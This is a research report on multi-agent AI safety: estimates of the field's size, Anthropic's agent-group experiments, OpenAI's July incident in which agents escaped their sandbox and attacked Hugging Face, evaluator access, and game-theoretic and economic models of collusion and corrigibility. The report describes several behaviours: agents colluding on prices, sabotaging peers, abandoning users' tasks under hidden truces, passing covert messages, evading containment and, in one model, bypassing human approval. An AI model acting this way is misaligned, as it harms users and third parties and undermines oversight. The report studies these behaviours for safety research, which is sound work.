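These figures are guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and describes its team as non-specialists in nearly all of them, though it asked about 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated 1–10 FTEs for one small agenda, and the researcher who ran it wrote in to say the number was 2. A commenter on the 2025 edition found that one entry listed three papers under titles that didn't exist, though the links led to real work, and suspected that a language model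 had made up the titles. A mistake like that doesn't affect the estimates for multi-agent work, but it is a reason not to rely on any single row.

A separate tally, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author listed 70 technical organisations, estimated the staff of each after looking at its website, and put each in one category. The "multi-agent alignment" category contained two organisations, Conitzer's laboratory with 8 FTEs and the company Softmax with 3. Their combined 11 FTEs were a little under 2% of the technical total.

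The 11 is weak support for the lower estimate of 10–15, because the tally has the same weakness as the 80-paper count. Each organisation has one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability, and any multi-agent researchers among them are not counted as such. The tally also contains errors, such as listing Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. Commenters objected that the author had counted only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics, and the author agreed.

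The two sources also define safety research differently. The Forum tally lists 85 technical safety FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while Arb Research counts more than 500 on post-training alone, mostly at laboratories. The estimated size of the field therefore depends far more on whether people who train chatbots to follow instructions count as alignment researchers than on anything to do with multi-agent safety.

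### A ceiling on displacement

Although rough, these numbers limit how much research effort single-model alignment could have lost to multi-agent safety by the end of 2025. If all 25 FTEs in the higher estimate would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment (a displacement share of 100%), alignment would have lost the equivalent of about 4% of a technical field of 600. According to the Forum tally, the field was growing by about 21% a year, or roughly 125 FTEs, so it would have made up the loss in two to three months. With a displacement share of 40%, the loss would be 10 FTEs, or about one month's growth.

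The ceiling would be too low if the counts missed many people who might work on single-model alignment instead. Adding 50 economists and game theorists whose relevant work no safety researcher has noticed would barely change it, because few of them would have worked on alignment otherwise. Adding 50 people inside the laboratories would raise it from 4% to about 12%, because a company could move them between a multi-agent team and a single-model one.

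FTE counts also don't show who does the work. Arb Research's list for the theory agenda includes the Hammond catalogue, which has 44 authors, but the whole agenda has 10 FTEs, so most of the authors must have given the subject only part of their time. Alignment probably loses less when many people each give a little time than when ten team supervisors leave, but the two look the same in a table of FTEs.

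Funders also can't use the ceiling to predict what the next grant will do, because it describes a field that was tiny at the end of 2025. A programme that tried to triple the number of multi-agent researchers in one year could recruit heavily from alignment, even if most existing multi-agent researchers came from elsewhere.

### Work that nobody counted

All these figures depend on public information, and companies have several reasons to keep safety research private. Delaney and colleagues mention that some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing would help competitors, and that researchers sometimes don't want to take the trouble to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited reporting that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Multi-agent work may be especially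 easy to miss, because the part companies have the best commercial reason to do, keeping a customer's agents from getting in one another's way, looks a lot like ordinary product engineering and doesn't require a safety paper.

The counts also miss some university work, for a different reason. Arb Research gathered preprints that mentioned "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts from a handful of forums and newsletters. A game theorist who proves a theorem about how programs can make binding promises to each other would be counted only if they used one of those phrases, they were already on the list, or someone compiling links noticed the paper. That theorem might be more useful to multi-agent safety than several of the papers in the table above. So the counts are least reliable for one of the main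 groups a funder might want to hire, and a low count doesn't show that universities have little to offer.

None of these counts measures quality, and Stein-Perlman's post prompted an argument about this too. Bogdan Cirstea took the small number of company papers as quite strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the top laboratories. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on control at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to settle the question. He still thought that research outside the laboratories had probably produced more safety progress in total, allowing for quality. That is the judgement of an experienced researcher who works outside the laboratories himself, and nobody in the thread offered data for or against it.

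Newer lists show the same pattern as the 80-paper count, at least for Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists 14 pieces of the company's safety work from the year to November 2025, none with a title about interactions between AI systems. It also names DeepMind among the funders of both the theory and the tools agendas for multi-agent safety.

None of the counts covers 2026, and the count of zero for companies is out of date. Anthropic published experiments on groups of its own agents in August 2026, and Google DeepMind announced a joint funding call for multi-agent safety the same year. The estimates of people are probably out of date too, but no one has published enough to say by how much, and a funding call takes time to produce working researchers. Such counts can change quickly. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on control. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research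 listed 22 pieces of work on control from all sources, estimated 5–50 FTEs, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those doing it.

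## What laboratories have learned from their own agents, and what outsiders can reach

Every agent in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments ran on a version of Claude, the company's own model. The published designs are detailed enough for a reader to judge whether each experiment needed a frontier laboratory.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic tested whether agents find more security flaws when they work together. It gave 45 agents a virtual computer each, a shared forum and the same instructions to look for flaws in 15 open-source programs and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. Anthropic compared this group with its usual method, which assigns independent agents to chosen parts of the code. Running on a model called Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens (fragments of text), and the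 group found 266 while processing 27 million.

That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison favours the group. The independent agents were told to search only the core of each program, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core, the two methods looked about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, though, so testing only independent agents would have given a poor idea of what the group would find.

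Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The games were all bad, but how the agents shared the work differed a lot between models. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, most of which never made it into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

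In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents run competing sellers with identical costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because sellers with identical costs can also reach identical prices by competing hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices were above cost or how many games it ran. The Fish experiment is better evidence about agents that can't talk to each other, because its prices can be compared with a calculated competitive price.

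The test of group decisions is much more precise. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four held favoured the wrong option, and the facts that should have settled the matter were scattered among individual agents. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model. A majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and 17–36% of the time in groups on the other models. Four agents voting at random would reach that majority about 31% of the time, so groups on some models did worse than chance. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time, so a test of single agents would have missed the failure.

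The last experiment imitated something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of one model worked on the same program for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the other two. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With every model, the agents soon mistook the others for saboteurs and began sabotaging them. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight either ended when one agent shut the others out by force or never ended.

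In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents made a truce by agreeing to a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them. If three different customers had sent those agents, two of those customers would have had their tasks dropped under a deal they never saw.

Anthropic concluded that good coordination doesn't emerge by itself from smarter models or from aligning each one individually. Its own results allow a more optimistic reading, because Mythos 5 did best at pooling facts, at making peace and, in another test, at choosing correctly when one of its four informants kept lying. Funders may be able to wait for better models to fix miscoordination, but not price-fixing, which a more capable agent could do more effectively.

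### What needed a laboratory

An outsider with enough money and an account that covered the same models could have run most of these experiments. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the tested models as unreleased, and it didn't alter any model's training for the experiments. The fight over programming languages used up to 1,440 hours of agent time per model (120 runs of three agents for four hours), which is expensive for a university group but doesn't require anyone's permission.

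Anthropic did have two advantages. It sees how its models behave in real use, which is where it got the idea for the last experiment. It can also change a model's training, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between rival vending businesses, Claude began lying to competitors, forming cartels and refusing refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training about business and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Any customer could have noticed the cartels, but only Anthropic could trace them to a likely cause and remove it. Opus 4.8 presumably differed from its predecessors in other ways too, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

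Anthropic also didn't test any groups that included a rival's model, though it expects real groups to be more varied than the ones it studied. Copies of one model tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents that think alike may find it easier to fix prices, or to make peace, than agents from different companies would. A developer that bears little of the harm from encounters between different companies' models has little reason to study them, but an academic with accounts at two companies could already run such a test.

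Companies' routine pre-release tests are narrower still. Developers publish the results in a "system card", a document released with a new model. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in any system card as of late August 2026 were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing a gap, but readers can easily check the claim against public documents.

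### Google DeepMind's testbeds

Google DeepMind has relied more on simulated worlds and theory. Its Melting Pot suite places newly trained agents in small simulations with agents they have not encountered before. In some simulations, the agents can exhaust a resource they all depend on. The code is public and the agents are small, so a university group can use the suite without access to a frontier model. However, language-model agents may behave quite differently, since their training has already exposed them to concepts such as price wars and treaties.

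In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), DeepMind's Nenad Tomašev and colleagues consider the agents that companies now sell and argue that human-level general ability could first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade services, even if no single agent has it. Testing each agent separately would then miss that ability. They propose keeping such agents inside controlled markets, with audits, reputation records and limits on contact with the outside economy. They offer a design and an argument, but no experiment showing that such a market would work.

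Google DeepMind has since asked outsiders to help build realistic test environments, including virtual marketplaces and workflows that cross several organisations. This is the first priority in its 2026 funding call. Anthropic's experiments left out encounters in these settings, and a shared environment would let researchers with ordinary accounts study them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI got some of its most important evidence about groups of agents by accident. In July 2026 it was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet. A mistake in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. Some agents found a way to leave messages for others, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11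 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score them.

Two accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which also published the METR report.

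METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked ruining their own test scores to run experiments whose results would help the group. Hammond and colleagues had this sort of conduct in mind when they wrote about group goals that no member has, although here the group's goal grew out of one that many members shared.

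The investigators had more access than outside researchers usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and questioned nine researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free queries. OpenAI also switched off filters that had been blocking their analysis, because text about a cyberattack closely resembles an attempt at one.

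For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled them and pointed out gaps. OpenAI then provided 1,196 records from a broader search, and METR says it significantly revised its report as a result. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, with no return visits, the public account would have been based on the initial sample selected by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

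METR's investigation was still limited to seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI in advance. These excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said the report notes where anything important to its conclusions is missing. METR also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access too.

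Nobody could read all the evidence either, because it comprised a thousand records that each ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore relied on agents to search and summarise the records. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. METR caught them making mistakes and said it couldn't rule out that they had misled it. It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

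OpenAI's report covers events that METR couldn't check. Agents in training runs had been leaving one another messages since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised system offline after an outage in early July, but the managers responsible for incidents still didn't understand how much the agents' messages mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI had full access for about six weeks but missed what was happening, and nobody there had the job of asking what the agents were telling each other.

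### Why the agents cooperated

Multi-agent researchers could learn most from the incident by finding out why separate agents joined forces so readily. At least three explanations are possible, and each needs a different test.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to take assignments from a coordinating agent played an important part. An OpenAI researcher made a similar suggestion to METR, which couldn't pursue it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported evidence that training had inadvertently contributed. Testing this properly would require training two versions of a model, one with the cooperative training and one without.

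The second possibility is that the agents learned this particular habit. According to OpenAI, the internal model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use. A researcher could investigate this with the training records and saved versions of the model from before and after those weeks.

The group may also have changed its members' behavior. Anderson points to agents that justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. But he also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may mostly have attracted agents inclined to misbehave. Rerunning the same model on the same tasks with and without the board would test this, but METR couldn't do so because it had no access to the main model. Although it could query GPT-5.6 Sol, that model made up only about 5% of the agents.

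OpenAI could in principle settle the first two questions, but readers would have to trust its answers. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover these root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Outsiders can sometimes observe agents' behavior as it happens. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs, as Anderson recounts. The institute was running the tests itself, so it didn't depend on the developer to notice. Governments can also sue, which can force a company to hand over records that METR could only request. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four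 firms*.

### Levels of access

Researchers need different things to answer different questions about the July incident, and the same is true of multi-agent safety in general.

| What a researcher can do | Multi-agent questions this allows | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Query a model | How groups of agents behave in a simulated market, negotiation or shared project | Anyone who can pay, for models on general sale |
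| Read its raw reasoning and internal states | Why an agent joined others or deceived them, and whether agents are passing hidden messages | The developer, a few chosen evaluators, and anyone for open-weight models |
| Retrain it | Which kinds of training lead agents to collude or to defer to one another | The developer, anyone for open-weight models, and to a limited extent customers of retraining services |
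| See records of its training and use | When a behaviour first appeared, and how often it happens outside experiments | The developer, and a few chosen evaluators for some records |

Outside researchers can do much of this work with queries alone. Queries were enough for the Fish experiment and, in principle, for nearly everything in Anthropic's paper. With queries, unlike other kinds of access, a researcher can also combine the best models of several companies in one experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free queries, though no deeper access to the models. Usage limits can still be a barrier for large studies. METR needed OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute to get through the Hugging Face records.

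Companies have let outsiders query models before release, too. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and the subjects it lists for GPT-5 include deception, scheming and cyberattacks but not interaction between agents. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can think of every useful test. Those tests examined each company's models in difficult simulated situations, and putting both companies' models into the same situation would have been a small further step.

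Agents' reasoning and internal states matter most when the agents are hiding something. Two agents can exchange a coded message in a conversation that looks innocent, and a researcher who sees only the conversation might never know. The agents' written reasoning may reveal the message, as it did in July. If it doesn't, the remaining option is to look for signs of the message in the model's internal computations.

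Anyone can do this with open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters. A university group can run copies of such a model, examine their internal states, train them to cooperate and see whether they start to defer to one another. Hammond and colleagues did a more limited version when they trained copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. Customers of a company's retraining service can add training to a model in this way, but they can't remove training it has already had, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

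Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and behaviour in groups can change abruptly from one model to the next, so findings from open-weight models may not apply to the strongest models. In Anthropic's test of group decisions, only Mythos 5 did well, so a researcher who had studied only the weaker models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the strongest. This matters less for research on why a behaviour arises than for research on how common it is among current products.

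Records of real use are the hardest to get, and some questions can't be answered without them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. Each agent's work could pass inspection, so only someone who could connect the tasks could detect the campaign. Anthropic could connect them because they all ran on its model. If the hackers had divided the tasks between Claude and a rival's model, each company would have held only part of the evidence. Customers' privacy is a good reason not to give such records to academics, so only the developers and perhaps a trusted evaluator can study them.

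### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators what Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, one of the organisations that hoped to do this work, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

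Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. METR had much less access for its earlier reviews of Anthropic. In 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

Anthropic is also using Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Anthropic's own October statement lists independence among the things an evaluator needs.

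OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and is due to test OpenAI's monitoring.

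Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

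Staff may still be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who read that story will probably hesitate to tell an assessor about a strange message board.

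None of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly about how agents interact, even though the incident that prompted the pledges was an interaction between agents. METR still has the best chance of studying this. It can choose its own priorities within the training run, and it will see saved versions of the model, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. With that access, it could investigate when agents begin to cooperate without permission, one of the questions it could not investigate in August. It could do so only for the run OpenAI has selected.

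Employee-like access at one company wouldn't show an evaluator how that company's agents treat a rival's agents. METR is also better placed than anyone else to study this, since it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides some precedent. Participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a single public report after each developer had approved what METR could disclose. Under a similar agreement, an evaluator could put two companies' unreleased agents into the same simulated market and publish the resulting prices. The autumn announcements don't include such a test.

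## What game theorists, economists and multi-agent learning researchers contribute

Researchers who can put two companies' agents into one market still have to decide what to test and how to tell collusion from ordinary competition. Game theorists, economists and multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers worked on versions of these problems long before language models could act as agents.

### Game theory

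Game theorists can often work out when people or programs will reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, and which arrangements would prevent it. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this to AI agents, which can do things people can't, such as read each other's code.

One of their examples has two charitable funds, each managed by an AI and each with its last $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whoever gives it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units and doesn't care about the other town. In tens of thousands of units, with Fund A's result first, the funds face these outcomes:

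| | Fund B gives to climate | Fund B cleans Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A gives to climate | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Fund A cleans Town A | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Fund B does, Fund A gets 1 more by cleaning its own streets than by giving to climate. The same is true for Fund B, so each fund gets 3, when each would have got 4 if both had given to climate. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, and players in them either "cooperate" (here, give to climate) or "defect" (clean their own streets).

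If the funds faced this choice every year, each could cooperate until the other defected, and then defect forever. A fund that defected first would get 5 once and 3 every year afterwards, instead of 4 every year. Cooperating is therefore the better plan for any fund that values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. But this is the funds' last $10,000, so neither can threaten to punish the other later.

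If both funds instead run copies of the same AI, each copy can reason that the other will probably decide as it does, so the realistic results are 4 each or 3 each, and it should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent that cooperates should expect a better result than one that defects, but not under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld say the debate offers little guidance on how to build agents that reason in either way. Copies don't cooperate automatically. In an Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to one another while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

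Cooperation has a firmer basis when players can read each other's code. Suppose donors demand transparency, so each fund publishes a program that reads the other fund's program and then chooses. Each fund could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 4. A fund that switches to any other program gets at most 3, so neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, and the idea goes back to the 1980s. It is very fragile, since one different line of code breaks it.

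Oesterheld's "ϵGroundedFairBot" is more robust. It cooperates outright with 1% probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. This would never end without the 1% chance, which eventually makes one program in the chain cooperate outright. Every program above it then copies that choice, so both funds cooperate.

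To see why nobody gains by defecting, suppose Fund B submits this program and Fund A submits one that cooperates with probability $p$. Fund A starts from 3, gains 2 if Fund B cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself, so on average it gets

$$3 + 2(0.01 + 0.99p) - p = 3.02 + 0.98p$$

This is highest when $p = 1$. Fund A gets 4 by always cooperating and 3.02 by always defecting.

A chain takes 100 runs on average, which needs almost no compute for a short program but a lot if each run calls a large language model. Raising the 1% to 25% would cut the average to four runs. A fund that always defected would then get 3.5, still less than 4.

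Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that these programs and his own cooperate with each other, so the two funds don't have to agree on a design in advance.

The theory explains what the funds' managers should submit, but not how an AI should reason if it has to work this out itself. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes the same criticism, that program games usually don't treat the programs themselves as rational players. Standard learning algorithms don't fill this gap, since Conitzer and Oesterheld report that they end up defecting in both repeated games and program games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) found the same for agents that repeatedly learn the best response to each other.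 Nobody can read a language model's decisions from its billions of parameters the way one can read a four-line program, so for now the theory's results apply most directly to promises that agents write as code.

### Groups of agents that each accept correction

Game theorists can also check whether agents that are safe individually make a safe group. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that each supply part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, where the service is only as good as its worse part. The public wants high quality, and the agents want nearly the same thing. Each agent's score is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the worse part, which they split if they tie. If both supply 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, so the other does better by dropping to 5, and this continues until both supply 0 and score 2, which is the only stable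 outcome. By adding more quality levels, a designer can make the agents' goals as close to the public's as they like, but the quality still falls to 0.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, did something similar for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They extended a model of one agent and one person. The agent can act, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off, and it doesn't know whether the action would be good or bad. If the person reliably approves good actions and blocks bad ones, an uncertain agent loses nothing by waiting. Real people make mistakes, so an agent waits only if it is uncertain enough. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits when

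$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the person decides more erratically.

Now suppose a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one manager who can block either. Both agents want what the firm wants, which is profit. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total profit is 0.4 times what the first would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. When both are running, they expect these results, with Agent 1's estimate first:

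| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Switching off is worse for both agents in every case. Agent 1 does better by launching no matter what Agent 2 does, and once Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 does better by launching too. Each expects the other's campaign to lose money and worries that if it waits, the manager may run only that one. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, though by their own estimates both would have done better if both had waited. They do this only because they disagree about which advertisement is good, not because they want power or have a hidden goal.

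The example is close to the boundary, since 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5, and Agent 1 gains only 0.02 by launching when Agent 2 waits. The manager is also very erratic and would approve a campaign worth 0.48 only about 62% of the time. The problem disappears for any number of agents if the total profit is the sum of what the campaigns would earn separately. Agrawal and colleagues say that the failure appears for many other ways of combining the results, and call it the norm. Their published plots cover only the weighted average in this example, and they promised the rest in a longer version.

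The model has two agents, one principal and no communication. It is more general than the one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which covered two special cases. Adding principals could make matters worse. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues considered two nations whose agents respond to the same threat to undersea cables. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both agents wait for people to decide, and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are stable, and an agent that expects the other to act does worse by waiting.

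A laboratory that tested either advertising agent alone would find that it accepted correction. Game theorists are good at finding such cases, but they need others to test whether real agents hold beliefs like these and respond to them this way.

### Economics

Economists have long studied cartels, and they can measure how far a market is from competition. The standard model is the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and shoppers choose among them. If the products are identical and every seller has the same costs, a rival can profit by undercutting any price above cost, so prices fall to cost. If the products differ a little, as in the market Fish and colleagues used, the competitive price is somewhat above cost, because some shoppers will pay more for the product they prefer.

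To compare markets, economists use the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the sellers' actual profit, $\pi^N$ is their profit under competition and $\pi^M$ is their profit if one owner controlled both firms. The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. In the Fish market, each seller earns about 22.3 under competition and 33.7 under a monopoly. If both charge 1.60, each earns about 27.2, so the profit gain is 4.9 divided by 11.4, or 0.43. The price alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether 1.60 was high.

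In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used this kind of market to test Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from experience. The program keeps a table with a score for each price it could set in each situation. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The score moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the profit the program just made plus the best score available in the new situation $s'$, which is multiplied by a factor $\delta$ because it lies in the future. The rule does not include rivals, but the programs still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again.

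Such punishment is important evidence of collusion, because prices can also be high when programs have learned badly. Punishment also makes undercutting unprofitable. In the Fish market, a seller that undercuts a rival's price of 1.92 gains at most about 7 in that round, then loses about 12 in every later round if the rival responds by competing forever. Undercutting is a mistake if the seller values the next round's profit at more than about 40% of this round's. The same reasoning would keep the two funds cooperating year after year.

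Economists doubted that Q-learning would cause trouble in real markets, because it needs long, expensive training and competitors can easily exploit it once it has learned. Fish and colleagues tested whether a program without these drawbacks would also collude. They used language models, which are already trained when a seller buys access to them. The agents' profit gain was close to 1 when the prompt stressed profit, and lower but still above 0 when it mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. When a rival set a low price, the agents lowered their own prices for several rounds and gradually raised them again, much as the Q-learning programs had. The agents still colluded when the researchers added random noise, gave one seller stronger demand, had the sellers use different algorithms or told the agents to care less about the future. They also colluded in auctions where the highest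 bidder wins and pays its own bid.

The behavior of a simple algorithm in a small simulated market correctly suggested how a very different technology would behave several years later. Anthropic's pricing test extended the work to more than two sellers, but it had no competitive benchmark, so a profit gain can't be calculated from its results.

Other economic experiments have moved on to subtler kinds of collusion, which don't require an agreement that a court could find. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and, without communicating, divided them among themselves. It also describes a 2026 study in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents.

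Economists also have the attention of competition authorities, which can already investigate companies. Alignment researchers mostly lack such an audience. Fish and colleagues presented their work in a seminar series of the European Commission's competition department. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

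But economists mostly treat the model as a black box. Fish and colleagues showed that concern about price wars causes their agents to set higher prices, and they say it is an open question what in the model's training produced this concern. The profit gain is also hard to calculate in a real market, because nobody knows exactly what profits would be under competition. This is one reason the evidence from German petrol stations is indirect.

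### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from rewards alone in an unchanging world can keep relying on what it has learned. An agent that shares its world with other learners can't, because their behavior changes as they learn.

The pricing market shows how this happens. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and each learns only which price would earn it the most in the current round. Seller A learns that 1.66 is best and switches to it. Seller B's best price is then about 1.55, and once B charges that, Seller A's best price is about 1.51. The shoppers haven't changed, but what each seller has learned goes out of date as soon as its rival learns to charge a different price. The sellers end up near the competitive price.

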